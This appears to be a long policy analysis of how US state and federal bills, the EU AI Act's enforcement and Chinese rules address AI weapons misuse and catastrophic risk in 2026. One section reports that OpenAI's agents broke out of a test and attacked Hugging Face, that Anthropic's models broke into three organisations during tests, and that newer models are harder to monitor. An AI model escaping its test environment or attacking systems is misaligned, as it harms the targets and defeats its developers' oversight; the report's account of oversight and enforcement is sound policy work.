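On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign. Microsoft has signed the whole EU Code of Practice and Meta none of it, so whether a company signed one document does not reliably show its view of the other.

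The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Weapons fall under the monitoring layer, which covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The list doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons, though the word "like" leaves room for them.

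A company could keep much of this pledge without protecting anyone. If it monitors a model, discovers that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent and releases it anyway, it has still kept its promise to monitor. The signatories also promise to remedy "any issues" but do not define an issue. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

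Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times reports that it is not legally enforceable, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, the accord may have a modest indirect effect, because directors can hardly claim they did not know about a model's knowledge of pathogens once an outside evaluator has warned a board committee about it in writing.

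### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties relevant to weapons misuse apply to large developers.

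The statute is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
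- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Biological and chemical misuse fits this definition well, but cyber misuse only partly fits. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, people are overseeing the model, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The developer's framework may still cover such attacks, but the statute does not clearly require this.

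Legislators also excluded information that is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test in AI 800-1 but uses a better baseline, because a developer cannot excuse an answer about nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same one.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to subjects including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. It must implement and comply with the framework. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

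When the developer releases a new model, it also publishes a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. It also sends the Office regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. These summaries give California some information about models that only employees can use, which China's filing procedure does not cover.

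The statute also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, since they are often the only people who can notice that a company has quietly stopped keeping its promises.

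### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York came close to adopting a stronger rule. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have had to make such a model safer or keep it off the market, whatever its own plan contained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended text drops the prohibition and follows California's approach instead.

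New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and it also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the state will know which companies it is responsible for overseeing.

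Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026. Its main addition, compared with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, is independent audits from 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a guide to a federal bill that would displace the three laws, groups them as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes".

An audit can test whether a company followed its plan or whether the plan was any good. To check compliance, an auditor looks for the tests the company promised, the minutes of the meeting that reviewed them and the classifier that was supposed to be running. To judge the plan itself, the auditor needs an outside standard. If Illinois auditors have only the company's own framework to measure against, they will be able to find broken promises but not to judge whether the promises were strong enough.

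SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to have a plan that covers certain subjects, follow it and report honestly. SB 315 adds checks by outsiders. None of these laws lists compulsory safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require classifiers, refusal training or identity checks, and they set no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

### A weak plan, and a strong plan that gets weaker

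One could still argue that these statutes make safeguards compulsory in practice, because large developers promise safeguards in their frameworks and the law obliges them to comply with those frameworks. Two hypothetical developers show how far this argument holds.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will test every model for help with biological weapons and that, if a model exceeds the threshold, senior staff will "consider appropriate mitigations". Its new model exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. The staff meet, consider a classifier, decide that it would annoy customers and release the model without one. The company then publishes the test results accurately. Because it has followed its framework and been truthful about doing so, California's attorney general would have great difficulty proving a breach.

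The attorney general's best argument would be that the document is too empty to qualify as a framework under SB 53. The statute requires a framework to cover mitigations, so a document that ruled them out or omitted them would probably not comply. But the statute requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" mitigations and sets no minimum standard, and a developer that writes "we consider them case by case" has described an approach.

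The other company starts with a strong plan, in which it promises to run a biology classifier on every public version of its models. After a few months its sales team complains about false alarms, and an engineer turns the classifier off while the promise is still on the website. This plainly breaches SB 53. The argument holds in this case because the law has turned a voluntary safeguard into a duty.

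But suppose the company amends its framework before turning off the classifier. It deletes the promise and publishes the new version, explaining that competing models already offer the same help. The statute requires a justification but doesn't require anyone to find it convincing. The company has 30 days to publish the change, so the public may not know about it at first. A court might hold that the old version binds the company until the new one is published, since the company must both publish its framework and comply with it, but that would preserve the safeguard for only a few more weeks.

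American law therefore requires a safeguard only for as long as the company goes on promising it. This still has some value, because the company can't drop or weaken its promise silently and has to explain its reasons to journalists, customers and its own staff. If it also sells in Europe, the AI Office can ask whether the weaker version still satisfies Article 55, which the company can't change by amending its own documents.

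However, enforcing these promises puts the companies with the most specific plans at the greatest legal risk, which is presumably the opposite of what legislators wanted. It is easier for a prosecutor to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a company to replace "we will block" with "we will assess whether to block", even if the engineers intend to go on blocking.

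### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband subsidy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

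An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces state law when Congress has legislated, or when an agency acts under a power Congress gave it. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or otherwise breaches the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between the states too heavily. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC makes the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on pre-emption.

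Federal pressure may still weaken state AI laws without a court judgment. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI statute. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices. According to EPIC, the new law lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since the statute was also controversial within Colorado, but legislators in other states have probably noticed what happened.

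As of late November 2026, no court had struck down a state's frontier-safety law because of the order. SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January, and only Congress has clear authority to override them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a federal AI law that would override state ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model convinced her that Congress should act. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for that idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of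 state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups each opposed parts of the draft.

The authors then split the draft into eleven bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

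| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published framework, an annual audit of compliance with it, registration, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
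| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill considers spending as well as revenue, which closes part of a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on research and earned $60 million over three years is "large" under the bill but not under SB 53. The bill is less flexible about computing power. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

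The definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 but makes an important change by counting help with a "cyber weapon" alongside CBRN weapons, even when a human directs the attack. The help need not be expert-level, as long as it is not publicly available. But the list of reportable incidents, like the EU's, omits near misses, such as a user who extracts a recipe for a toxin but is caught before making it.

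Each violation of the main duties would cost up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Operating without registration would cost $10,000 a day. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

#### Whether the bill would catch the weak plan

The company that only promised to "consider" mitigations would probably pass the annual audit, because the auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework. But the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and could use them to rule out such promises. If the company were in the top tier, an independent verification organisation would also have to judge whether its framework and mitigations were adequate.

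The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer at least does not write this standard for itself, but the standard is loose. A model expected to make drugs cheaper and science faster has large benefits, and an assessor has no agreed way to weigh them against a small chance of an epidemic.

If the assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor has a further week to state whether that response is adequate. The section on assessments penalizes developers for refusing access or failing to answer, but it does not expressly require them to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the bill's force would depend on how that official writes them.

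The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill would require assessors to hold a licence and provide evidence that they are independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. But assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

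#### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court in Washington. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

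The Secretary could also make an order depend on whether a model has particular safeguards. For example, if the Secretary found that a model was about to give a terrorist group serious help with a pathogen, the order could prohibit the developer from offering the model unless a biology classifier was running. The law would then require the safeguard, but only from that developer and for that model. The requirement would come only after the company had built the model and perhaps released it, and it would lapse when the emergency ended.

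Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require government review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model for at least 30 days so the agency could check it for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. Of the American proposals so far, this comes closest to a general duty to install specific safeguards before release. The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary access for such reviews and expressly does not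 authorise compulsory licensing.

### Ceiling or floor

Section 9 of the July bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and state purchasing rules. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could argue in court that a statute already in force imposes no "new" obligations.

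This ban is narrower than the June draft's, and the change won over some critics. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI praised the narrower pre-emption in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But the June ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the summary of the July bill mentions no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the pre-emption of state safeguards. The group also complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report a breach. The June draft had included protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

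In a new section-by-section summary dated 19 November, Trahan instead calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the reported changes would remove the emergency orders.

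On the same day, Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a second bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately sent to Congress.

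| Proposal | Stricter state rules on catastrophic risk | Who could stop a dangerous model | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Barred in three areas | The Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee |
| Trahan's November revisions | Remain | The Secretary of Commerce, unless the new text changes this | Obernolte has not agreed |
| SAFE AI Act | Remain | The federal government, in an emergency | Outline only |
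| Anthropic's draft | Overridden in part | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

#### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need a consistent standard across all fifty states. States may define the same product differently, and in online safety, some already require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do so. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he warns that such conflicts burden small businesses most.

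That complaint is reasonable about AI law in general but weak about these three statutes, which closely resemble each other. The California and New York laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU. A better argument for federal law is that a pathogen released in Chicago could spread beyond Illinois, and the people who know which steps defeat real attackers mostly work for federal agencies. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

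#### The case against

Fiefia worries most about how long the temporary ban would last. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, attributing the ban to the FRONTIER Act, although it comes from the June draft. His point applies even more to a ban with no end date. If Congress set a standard in 2027 and the models of 2029 could do something nobody foresaw, states could not respond in the pre-empted areas. Butler would prefer that Congress adopt the strongest protections states have developed and let courts settle direct conflicts.

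The July text could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and the outside assessments a year after the first assessor obtained a licence. If the ban on state rules took effect at once, SB 53 could lose its force at least a year before the federal duties replaced it. A company could use that gap to drop a safeguard.

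A floor avoids most of these problems but creates another, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. Deadlines are easy to compare. California's 15 days for incident reports would yield to the federal 72 hours, while a state limit of 24 hours would stand. But suppose a state required developers to publish their biological test results in full, while the federal law let them withhold details for public safety. The state rule would give the public more information, but some of it may also help someone make a weapon. Courts would have to decide whether the state rule was more protective, probably case by case, and companies would lose some of the certainty they wanted from a federal law.

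### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act was still waiting in September for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped to get one in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was considering whether to proceed without him. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

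The next Congress will be more favourable to the floor approach, because Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to reach a final vote, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. The president, who opposes binding AI rules, could still veto the bill. If every Democrat voted to override the veto, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

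At the panel that Keith covered on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect one either. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.

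## Penalties and whether they are imposed

By early December 2026, no authority in the EU, the United States or China had publicly penalised an AI developer for lacking a weapons-misuse safeguard. The law in all three provides for penalties, but their sizes differ greatly.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who imposes or seeks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
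| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, in court |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general, in court |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Usually no fine for a first deception; about $53,000 for each breach of an existing order | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Suspension of the service, plus any fines under other laws | The CAC and other departments |

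Whether a fine deters a company depends heavily on how likely the company thinks it is to be fined. Suppose a company would earn an extra €50 million by releasing a model without a biology classifier, and the fine for doing so is €600 million. If the company puts the chance of a fine at 5%, the expected fine is €30 million and the release is still profitable. At 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, which is more than the company would gain. Real companies also worry about their reputation and rarely calculate this precisely, but they do notice whether an authority has ever used its powers.

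### From information request to fine in the EU

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. This authority comes from Article 88. It prevents a slow national regulator from delaying a case, but it also means that no other regulator can step in if the Office hesitates. Under Article 89, businesses that build products on a model may complain to the Office about the model's provider, and under Article 90 the Scientific Panel may send it a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Office also has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with providers.

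The Office normally begins by asking the provider for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the request to state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" the information and remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The title is misleading because in some other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. According to Mondaq, the same rule applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, when they fall under the AI Office. But Article 91, which covers the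 underlying models, has no such category. A heading can hardly cancel a duty in the statute, though a provider might argue that the Office made its questions voluntary by calling them simple. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had also told the European Parliament that requests would "become mandatory" in August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A provider that receives a simple request therefore has to answer it completely, correctly and on time, but does not have to change its model.

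If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, but it must first consult the member states' AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also have the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see which questions the evaluators ask.

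These powers would be well suited to testing for weapons misuse, because employee-level access would let evaluators compare a model with and without its safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rules on corrective measures have a gap. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. So if a provider's own documents showed that it had no protection against biological misuse, the Commission would apparently still have to evaluate the model before requesting a classifier to block such misuse.

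The Commission has two ways around this. First, it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and Article 93 does not require it to evaluate the model first. A company threatened with withdrawal may well offer the missing safeguard itself, and the Commission can then make that offer binding. Second, in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures on a provisional finding of a breach, which may include stopping a model from reaching the market. But this emergency power appears in the implementing regulation, which the Act authorises to settle detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A developer could argue in court that a power to keep its product out of Europe goes beyond these.

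The Commission can impose a fine without waiting for any of these measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. The consolidated text of July 2026 sets the same ceiling for all of these, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for obstructing requests and evaluations. That figure may come from Article 99, which sets a similar limit for misleading authorities about AI systems.

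The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

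The fixed amount therefore matters only to smaller companies. It can be ruinous for them, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion. The maximum is based on turnover in the financial year before the decision, and the choice of year matters more in this industry than in most. If a developer's revenue tripled between 2025 and 2026, its maximum fine would be three times as high in a 2027 decision as in a 2026 one.

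Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, though the Commission may restrict confidential material to outside lawyers and experts. Article 94 adds general procedural rights. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. The Commission also takes into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code might reduce the fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

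### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission learned of serious incidents before it had the power to compel anyone to explain them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and an official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

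The EU sent AI companies its first information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported a spokesman's confirmation of the requests on the 26th. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about enforcing the Act, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* dates to the weekend of 29 August.

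More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, and the news site Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. The Office had two sets of questions. One covered how companies secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor them once they are on the market. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 applies only to the copyright questions, so far fewer companies may have had to answer the safety questions. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

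The public descriptions of these questions do not mention CBRN weapons. The Office may have asked about them under Article 55, since the Act's recitals list them, but the summer's incidents evidently had priority. In October, Virkkunen said that the risks were for now mainly in cybersecurity, and that the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons was a more serious danger for the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. As a legal position, that would go further than Article 55, which allows a dangerous model if the provider has dealt with the risk.

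The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers raise the serious objection that a company whose model escapes has not placed it on the market. But a company that already sells a similar model in Europe may find it hard to argue that the Commission has no authority over its testing practices.

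On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Office also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

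The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Virkkunen said much the same in November, when the Office was still analysing the first replies. Punto Informatico is therefore premature in calling the requests an investigation. By early December, the Commission had taken the first of the four steps twice, but it had not announced any model evaluation, corrective measure, withdrawal or fine under these powers.

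### State penalties and the first alleged breach in California

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it, failing to report an incident and making false statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, though employees can sue over retaliation for certain reports.

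A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even a dozen violations at $1 million each would cost it only about five hours of revenue, and the statute does not specify how to count violations when a company leaves a safeguard off for several months or across several models. The attorney general's lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the penalty. The state could demand internal documents, and a judgment that the company had lied about protection against biological weapons would count against it in later disputes with customers, insurers and victims.

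New York's legislature first passed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Texas's AI statute allows up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure, but it punishes developers who intend their systems to encourage crime or physical harm. It is unlikely to penalize a developer that was merely careless about what information its model contains.

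The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model launched under the "High" cybersecurity category. The group said that the framework required safeguards against a model at that level acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

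OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state had not announced a lawsuit by early December.

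Neither side disputed that OpenAI had to follow its framework, so the case depends on what one passage in it means. OpenAI wrote that passage and interprets it in its own favour. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and a Californian judge might do the same here. But this case involves a statute with penalties, and judges are generally reluctant to punish a defendant for breaking an obligation that it could reasonably have understood differently. A quick ruling would help other developers even if the penalty were nominal.

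Virkkunen told ECO in November that several American states were already investigating the summer's incidents, but did not name the states. No state has publicly confirmed a breach of a frontier-safety law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power over claims

The FTC can act against a developer without any AI statute, because federal law already bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. If a developer kept advertising a biology classifier that its engineers had turned off, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The company might argue that many customers do not care about the classifier, but the FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters.

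In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, for exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons at places such as schools. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but paid no fine. This is typical, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. Instead it obtains an order, which often lasts twenty years, and can seek about $53,000 for each violation of that order. The number of violations can be very large if a company makes the same false claim to a million users.

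The FTC's power over deception depends on what a company has claimed, so it would not cover a developer that openly says it has no biological safeguards. The FTC might instead call the model's release unfair, if it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. But a court would have to accept that a small chance of a terrorist attack makes an injury "likely", and most of the people at risk would not be the developer's customers.

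On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The inquiry had apparently led to no public complaint by early December, and agencies often close such inquiries without filing one. It could still reveal whether the companies' public descriptions of their safeguards match what their engineers do. State officials would also like to know this.

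### Suspensions and small fines in China

The Interim Measures contain no schedule of fines. Article 21 first refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where these do not provide a penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

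The fines in related rules are mostly small. A company that fails to file a recommendation algorithm can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for breaches with especially serious consequences. Such breaches include failing to stop prohibited content, which could in principle include instructions for a weapon. For a company whose main product is a chatbot, however, suspension is by far the worse threat. The CAC can suspend a service without first going to court, and failure to file gives it a simple reason to do so.

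The regulator has used these powers often. In April 2025 it began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against some 3,700 accounts. Unfiled services were among its main targets, but the product total also includes products with other faults, so it does not show how many companies had skipped the filing.

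Local offices had already begun to enforce the rules against individual companies. In 2024, authorities in Chongqing acted against a company that offered the public access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment or filing. In another case there, an office suspended text generation on an AI writing site for 15 days because the site had produced prohibited content.

The campaign's stated targets do not include weapons. The CAC named unfiled products, tools that undress people in photographs, lessons in faking faces and voices, poor control of training data and missing labels. In the second phase it targeted rumours, impersonation and sexual content. No published Chinese penalty seems to concern a model that helped with a CBRN weapon or a destructive cyberattack. The CAC could have handled such a case quietly during a filing, and would have good reason not to publicise it.

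China's record shows that frequent enforcement does not by itself protect against mass-casualty weapons. A Chinese developer can expect the CAC to act if it launches an unfiled chatbot, but has much less reason to expect anyone to check a chatbot's answers about nerve agents. The EU's duty covers such answers, but no developer has yet been penalised for breaching it.

### Whether the AI Office should punish someone soon

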